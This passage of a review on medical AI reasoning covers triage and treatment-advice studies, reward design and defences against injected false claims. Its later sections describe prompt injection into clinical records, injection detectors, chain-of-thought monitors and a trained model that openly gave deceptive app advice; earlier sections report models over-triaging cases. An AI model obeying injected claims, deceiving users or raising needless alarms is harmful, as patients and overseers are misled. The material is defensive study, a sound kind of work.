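Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases that real people had described online. Each model answered every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of its 450 answers, and 216 of those (48% of all its answers) advised more urgent care than the case needed.

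The cases included only two emergencies, so the study can't show that this caution protects people who are seriously ill. GPT-5 recognized the emergencies in 18 of 20 attempts without reasoning and in 17 of 20 with it, which is no real difference. The reasoning model o4-mini-high was best at recognizing when people could look after themselves, although it did so only 48% of the time. But 44 of its 140 errors were under-triage, so it raised fewer needless alarms but gave more false reassurance.

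In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, extended thinking made two Claude models slightly less accurate, mostly because they became too cautious. The difference was three cases out of 60 for Claude Opus and one for Claude Sonnet, from a single run. Reasoning may therefore make triage advice either more or less cautious, and these studies don't establish that it causes missed emergencies.

### Unsafe treatment advice

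Wrong treatment advice can injure a patient as badly as a missed emergency. It ranks second because the patient usually has to take another step, such as buying a medicine or getting a prescription, and a pharmacist or doctor may notice the mistake. But many treatments need no such step, such as changing the dose of a medicine the patient already has at home.

Xiao and colleagues' questions covered inhalers, antibiotics and oxygen. Their category of major safety errors included both unsafe medication advice and false reassurance, so the 3.3% to 10.0% in the table isn't a rate for treatment errors alone.

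In December 2025, Utah launched a pilot with the company Doctronic that lets an AI system complete some prescriptions itself, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The system can renew 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, but not painkillers, injections or drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), the patient picks a past prescription and answers clinical questions, and the AI sends an approved renewal straight to the pharmacy. People oversee the early renewals. After that, the system is to work alone unless it refers a case to them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting a new drug or changing a treatment plan.

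A second pilot, with Legion Health, covers renewals of some psychiatric drugs. DevStyleR reports that the pilot excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines and requires the AI to pass many cases to a clinician.

Limiting these systems to renewals probably reduces harm the most, because a clinician has already chosen the treatment. Early human review can detect common errors but not rare ones. If physicians checked the first 500 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 600 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 500 is about 5%, since (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Reviewers may also miss errors that come from the patient's account. For example, doctors usually avoid some blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy, but a renewal could look correct if the patient hadn't mentioned being pregnant.

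There is a little evidence that reasoning can contribute to bad treatment choices. On an examination question, MedGemma-4B, a small model, named the right antidote to a poison partway through its chain of thought but then chose a harmful drug. Xiao and colleagues tested only final replies. The safeguards Utah describes rely on restricting drugs and checking decisions, and do not depend on whether the AI's stated reasons are faithful.

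### Agreeing with the patient's own theory

People often already have an idea about what is wrong. This failure ranks below unsafe treatment because the idea may be right, or wrong but harmless. Some participants in Bean and colleagues' study asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a related kind of influence by adding a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of care were acceptable, the remark raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%. However, 30 of the 32 recommendations that changed with the remark were still acceptable. With and without the remark combined, only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. In cases that needed prompt care and had one right answer, under-triage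 was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A single reassuring remark did little harm in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, but they measured only the final recommendation, so the test doesn't show whether the remark worked through the model's reasoning. Repeated pressure is more dangerous, as Joy and Farhan's five-turn conversations showed. They also compared reasoning settings and found that more reasoning helped three of the four models resist longer. This comparison is some of the best evidence on whether reasoning makes a difference.

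### Advice that changes with wording or identity

Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study sent a model very similar messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one reply, so neither could have known that the advice could change with small differences in wording.

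Even identical wording can produce different advice. Xiao and colleagues repeated each question about ten days later, and 6% to 15% of the paired replies were clinically inconsistent. The companies may have updated their chatbots in between, so this variation may not all be random. Many changes will be harmless, and some will correct an earlier error. In Xu and colleagues' study of edited questions, both clinicians judged about one in eight answer changes potentially harmful.

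The evidence on demographics is less clear. When the patient described needed prompt care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no significant effect of race or sex, but their data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, the system under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, but these numbers are too small to show whether race had an effect. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the study compared naming a patient's race with leaving it out. A test that named both races might give a different result.

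These consumer tests measured only whether the advice changed. In Xu and colleagues' study, the smaller models' outputs rarely mentioned the edit that had flipped the answer, but that doesn't show that the reasoning caused the flip.

### A convincing explanation of a wrong answer

Explanations come last in this order because they can do harm only by leading someone to act on bad advice. But they can make any of the other failures harder to notice.

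Afolabi and colleagues compared how physicians and the public judge chatbot replies. They took 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a short reply. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. A high score is good on every measure except potential harm:

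| Rater and measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay readers: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
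| Lay readers: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's replies, while lay readers rated all three models favourably. Lay readers rated ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91 for trustworthiness, a much smaller gap than in the physicians' accuracy ratings. Afolabi and colleagues describe little separation in the lay ratings, although lay readers rated ChatGPT clearly highest for practical steps and found Gemini easiest to understand.

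The most useful result may be that the physicians gave all three models almost the same scores for logical consistency, although accuracy differed. A reply can be logically consistent and still be medically weaker than another, so patients can't reliably judge a reply by whether it makes sense.

A study this small can suggest a problem but not measure it. The physicians' averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.49. The usual formula for converting this to the reliability of one rater gives:

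single-rater reliability = 0.49 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.49) = 0.16

One physician's rating of one reply is therefore very weak evidence. The lay readers averaged about 25 years old, all had or were studying for a degree, and none was asking about their own illness. Thirty forum posts can't represent the questions worried patients ask, and a different panel might rank the models differently.

The study shows that lay readers' average trust didn't closely follow the replies' average accuracy. That is a weaker finding than showing that readers believed the wrong replies, which the study didn't test separately. The readers saw only the replies, so the study doesn't show whether a reasoning trace would have helped or misled them. A direct test would give patients matched replies, some right and some wrong, and vary whether each included an explanation.

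Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave a rationale and a confidence rating with each recommendation. They under-triaged 23 emergencies, all with high confidence. But 95.6% of all their ratings were high-confidence, so if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 misses would still have come with high confidence about a third of the time (0.956²³). One participant in Bean and colleagues' study, asked to justify a decision, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

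## Training and system design to make reasoning more reliable

In *Fleming-R1*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded their medical model only for a correct answer in the required format, because a model may learn to earn a more complicated reward without reasoning any better. Other developers have added rewards for the reasoning itself, checked it step by step, or tried to stop false statements from influencing the answer.

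### Rewarding the form of the reasoning

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned to imitate reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for about 5,000 MedQA questions. Reinforcement learning on another 5,000 questions followed, and each question went through four steps:

1. The model writes five responses. Each has a reasoning section, divided into a first impression and a careful analysis, and then a conclusion.
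2. A program calculates a reward for each response.
3. It compares that reward with the average for the five.
4. The algorithm makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely.

The reward and the comparison are:

reward = 10 × accuracy + structure + 0.5 × consistency

advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) ÷ standard deviation of the five

The accuracy score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The structure score is 1 if the response has the required sections, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. The consistency score is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages the model from drifting into another language.

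Accuracy accounts for most of this reward, but dividing by the standard deviation can give the smaller components as much influence on training. Suppose all five responses have perfect structure and consistency and only one is correct. The rewards are 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the correct response has an advantage of 2. If all five are correct but only one conclusion refers back to the reasoning, the rewards are 12, 11.5, 11.5, 11.5 and 11.5, and that response also has an advantage of 2. On questions the model has mastered, training therefore reinforces the cross-reference as strongly as it reinforces a correct answer on a question the model usually gets wrong.

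The table compares Clinical-R1 with the original model and with one that had the same first stage but a reward only for accuracy and a general format. The last three rows are average counts per response on MedMCQA:

| Measure | Original model | Simpler reward | Clinical-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy | 42.0% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| MedMCQA accuracy | 46.8% | 48.9% | 58.1% |
| Patient findings cited | 1.42 | 2.31 | 5.47 |
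| Wrong options rejected | 1.84 | 2.33 | 3.24 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Training did not directly reward citing findings or rejecting options. The language models Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 later counted how often responses did either, and no clinician checked the counts. Some counts must be wrong, because MedMCQA questions have four options and a response can't reject more than three wrong ones. Clinical-R1 also made more unsupported claims per response than the original model, although they were a smaller share of its claims because it made about twice as many correct ones.

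In one question, a woman with lymphoma had received radiation for breast cancer years earlier, and the models had to choose the risk factor responsible for the lymphoma. The model trained with the simpler reward mentioned the radiation but chose "previous breast cancer". Clinical-R1 distinguished the breast cancer from its treatment and correctly chose the radiation.

The reasoning is clearly better there, but Gu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean medical accuracy and grounding in the case. The reward for referring back compares two parts of the model's text, and a model could select radiation first and then generate both parts to match. Gu and colleagues did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Xu and colleagues found that models with medical or reasoning training could still do well when their chains were damaged, so better-looking reasoning may not determine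 the answer.

In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), the credit for a correct answer depends on whether retrieved documents support the explanation. *FaithMed* (2026) scores individual reasoning steps against rubrics designed by clinicians, and reports gains in both accuracy and rubric scores. An explanation supported by evidence is easier to check, but that support doesn't show that the model used the evidence to reach its answer.

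### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a chain instead of only the final answer. Developers can use the scores to reward the model in training, to choose between several chains, or to point a reader to a suspect step.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a test for these models with 6,500 medical questions. Each question has a sound chain and a damaged one, and 86 physicians took part in the review. The damage comes in 14 types:

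| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundant step; circular argument |
| Soundness | False medical fact; contradiction; ignored patient context; overconfident claim; missing safety check; invented finding; reversed cause or time order |
| Sensitivity | Missing prerequisite; misleading distractor; dismissed alternatives; wrong number; too few possible diagnoses |

In one damaged chain, the fifth step contains a made-up blood test result that later steps rely on, yet the chain still reaches the right diagnosis, a type of ovarian tumour. A test that checks only final answers would score this chain as fully correct.

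The main score averages F1 for finding faulty steps and F1 for recognizing sound ones:

PRMScore = ½ × F1(faulty steps) + ½ × F1(sound steps)

| Model | PRMScore | Faulty steps flagged | First faulty step flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 41.5% | 67.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 86.6 | 75.7% | 92.3% |

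QwQ-32B flagged nearly every step, including 84% of the sound ones, which is the only reason it seems good at finding the first error. The trained model flagged the first faulty step with no earlier false alarm in 89.0% of damaged chains, and raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of sound chains.

It caught 97.5% of the wrong numbers but was weaker on other clinically important errors. It caught 67.2% of the false medical facts. Among omissions, which leave no false sentence to notice, it caught 68.8% of the missing safety checks and only 53.4% of the missing prerequisites. Adding training examples with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20.2 points and the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

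The trained model had the advantage of learning from errors made by the same process as the test errors. About a third of the steps in a damaged chain were faulty, and naturally occurring errors may be rarer and less obvious. Physicians agreed on whether a step was faulty only 84.7% of the time (kappa 0.69).

### Grading damaged reasoning

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, damaged chains in seven ways and had a language model, Qwen3-8B, grade them again. The grade adds up merits such as coherence and evidence, subtracts penalties for hallucinations and useless steps to give S, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

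grade = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10S))

Inserting steps from another question, or replacing the original steps with them, lowered the grade by 27% to 51%. Deleting key steps or multiplying numbers by a random factor between 2 and 10 lowered it by only 4% to 7%. The grade was lower when wrong steps came at the end of a sound chain (0.477) than when they came at the beginning (0.540).

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reorganizing a chain harms it more than a single factual error does. But they measured how the chain's quality was judged, and no model continued from the damaged text, so the experiment can't show whether any answer would change. The formula also turns large drops in S into small drops in the grade near the top of the scale. Halving S from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the grade only from 0.998 to 0.953.

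The automatic grader penalized altered numbers only slightly. This is mainly a reason to be cautious about the grader, because a dose ten times too high could kill a patient. Three geriatricians' ratings tended to rise with the automatic grades, but one group, making up 12.4% of the chains, had an average grade of 0.942 even though most of its conclusions did not match the correct answer.

### Voting and declining to answer

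Another remedy, which requires no change to the model, is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. This helps when errors are scattered. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%.

Voting among a model's answers has had mixed clinical results. Zhu and colleagues found that voting among five attempts from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 65.6% to 67.9% on PubMedQA and from 39.0% to 41.4% on a task of rating how ill older patients were. On open-ended clinical questions, it lowered accuracy from 22.9% to 20.6%.

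When Zheng and colleagues sampled 64 chains per question, weighting the votes by step scores improved on a plain vote in all six comparisons, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Picking the single chain with the best score did worse than a plain vote in five of the six. Step scores are therefore more useful for finding faulty reasoning than for choosing answers.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, adding examples to the prompt helped more than voting. Five reasoning chains, some good and some bad, shown with their grades, raised accuracy on the severity task from 39.0% to 73.8%. Five questions with answers but no reasoning raised it only to 43.6%. Qwen3-8B graded the examples and also judged the results, which may have inflated the gain.

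A system could also decline to answer when repeated attempts at a question produce different answers. This would miss errors the model repeats on every attempt, as Kim and colleagues' consistency test showed. Built-in reasoning isn't a reliable fix either, because it made Qwen models slightly less likely to decline to answer.

### Keeping false statements out of the decision

Zhou and colleagues tested two defences against the false claims in MedMisBench. The first was a warning that added medical statements might be false, outdated or irrelevant. On 600 questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Gemini's accuracy on the original questions also fell from 85.3% to 81.5%, which would be a drawback if it recurred in a larger test.

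The second, web search, reduced how often Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled from 81.5% to 16.1% on a small set of very hard questions, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was still misled 40.7% of the time. Pro's percentages are consistent with 22 failures in 27 questions before and 5 in 31 after, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested a more targeted defence. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to a model's input to change its decision. After the system answers, the defence works as follows:

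1. A language model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A second check asks whether any of the judgements supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a model assesses each judgement using the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
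4. The software deletes unsupported judgements and the system answers again.

The table shows how often false claims from MedMisBench moved a correct answer to the targeted wrong option. The system was MDAgents, in which one or more copies of a model handle a case, here running Qwen3.8-27B:

| Source of the questions | No defence | Warning | Check against findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25.5% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
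| MedMCQA | 34.0% | 26.4% | 4.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 36.1% | 28.7% | 5.4% |

In a separate test on MedQA questions with no attack, the defence changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. Discussion between several copies of a model was a much less dependable defence. With Llama-3.3-70B, injected text succeeded 52.2% of the time against a single copy and 60.9% against MDAgents, probably because every copy reads the same false text.

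Models that followed an injection often had the knowledge to reject it. When Sakib and colleagues asked these models to judge the injected text against the findings alone, the models rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

This defence depends on the findings being true. If a referral letter says that the silver-haired boy probably has leukocyte adhesion deficiency, that is a judgement, and his hair and vacuoles count against it. But if the letter falsely records that his umbilical cord was slow to separate, the software would use this false finding as evidence for the diagnosis. The check could also reject a genuine guideline that is newer than the checking model. The defence was weaker on free-text answers based on retrieved documents, where it reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1%.

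Some defences make the system decline to answer. Two injection detectors, PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel, blocked any record they flagged. On MedQA, they reduced successful attacks on the Qwen version of MDAgents from 26.8% to about 18.5% without lowering accuracy on clean records. They still missed many injections that read like ordinary clinical notes.

The main results of both studies concern the model's decisions, so they don't show whether the remaining failures became harder to see. Linzmayer and Elhadad raise this possibility and leave it for future work. Suppose a model follows 40 false statements and mentions 20 of them. If a defence cuts the total to 25 but the model now mentions only 5, 20 failures are still hidden, and a doctor has less reason to suspect them.

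### Training models to mention what influenced them

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to describe how added information affected their answers. They used three methods:

- The model learned from responses written by a copy of itself that had extra guidance on explaining the added information.
- The model wrote its own responses, and the guided copy scored them token by token.
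- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its answer and its chain both showed the influence.

They tested two Qwen3.5 models and Mistral Small 3.2 on 12 tasks, with three monitors. Since a model would have given some of the hinted answers anyway, they calculated a range for how often a monitor detects the answers that a hint caused. Let p₀ be how often the model gives the target answer without the hint, p₁ how often it does so with the hint, and D the share of target answers with the hint where the monitor detects its influence:

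R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

lowest possible detection rate = (D + R − 1) ÷ R, or 0 if negative

highest possible detection rate = D ÷ R, or 1 if greater

If p₀ is 20%, p₁ is 50% and D is 60%, then R is 0.6, and the monitor could be detecting anywhere from a third to all of the answers the hint caused.

Fu and colleagues multiplied each limit by the share of non-target answers that the monitor correctly did not flag. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26. Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. With one monitor, it raised Mistral's lower-limit score from 36.6 to 61.6 out of 100, but it raised Qwen3.5-9B's by less than 0.1.

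The reward needs care before anyone uses it in medicine. It gives 4 points for following the added information and saying so, −2 for following it silently, and 0 for ignoring it in both the answer and the chain. If the model mentions the information with probability d when it follows it, the average reward for following is:

4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2

This is positive once d exceeds one third, so a model that often admits its influences can earn more reward by following a false hint than by resisting it. In one published example, the trained models disclosed more but still gave deceptive advice. They promoted a data-collecting app as private and openly explained that pressure for downloads had led them to do so.

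The clinical evidence is limited. The training data included healthcare questions, and one of the three methods improved Qwen3.5-4B's scores on a health task with all three monitors. In such tasks, though, the added information is relevant evidence that the model should use, such as a medical finding. The monitors also knew what had been added, which a hospital usually would not, and they read the chain of thought rather than the response that a patient would see. Fu and colleagues say their gains do not establish better faithfulness.

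### A test protocol for a hospital

A hospital can test its own system without access to the model's internals, using de-identified records in the form the system normally receives. Around 200 cases would be a reasonable start, with common problems and dangerous ones reported separately. Before the test, clinicians should write down the acceptable answers for each case and run several versions of it:

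| Version | Example | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, run five times | The original record | Accuracy, and how often the answer varies |
| Same meaning | Reworded history, reordered sections | Answer flips beyond the ordinary variation |
| Decisive fact changed | Kidney function now too poor for a drug | Correct changes of answer, and explanations that still state the old fact |
| Cited evidence removed | The result that the explanation relied on | Change in the answer |
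| False statement added | A copied diagnosis, an invented allergy, a wrong guideline | Uptake, minus the rate without the statement |
| True statement added in the same place | A confirmed allergy | How often the system uses it correctly |

The true statement is an essential control, because a system that ignored every note would look perfectly resistant to false ones. If patients use the system, the hospital should add conversations in which the patient leaves out a key fact or keeps insisting on a wrong diagnosis.

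The test would then run in this order:

1. Two clinicians check every edit before the system sees it, and drop cases that no longer make sense or whose right answer is unclear.
2. The hospital records the model version, settings and full prompt, and runs all versions in new conversations.
3. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading judge whether each answer is right, whether it relies on the false statement, whether the record supports it, and how much harm it could do. They should review a random sample of all responses, not only failures.
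4. Reviewers check the response, and the trace if there is one, for any mention of the false statement. Repeating the statement as fact should count separately from saying that it came from the record.
5. If the hospital uses a monitor, it measures the share of misled answers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor should read the same altered record as the system.
6. The hospital repeats the test with each proposed defence, and compares uptake, disclosure and accuracy on the unchanged cases.

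Reports should give the upper and lower limits for disclosure from Fu and colleagues' formula. These limits will be closer together if the false statements support answers that the system rarely gives on its own. Reports should also include the clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, and the number of harmful answers per 1,000 responses for each version.

Confidence intervals should treat each case as one unit, because five runs of the same record are not independent. With 200 cases, an uptake of 20% has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 26%. Even if none of the 200 produced a harmful answer, the true rate could be about 1.5%. The hospital should withhold some cases from the developer and rerun the test whenever the model, the prompt or the search tool changes.
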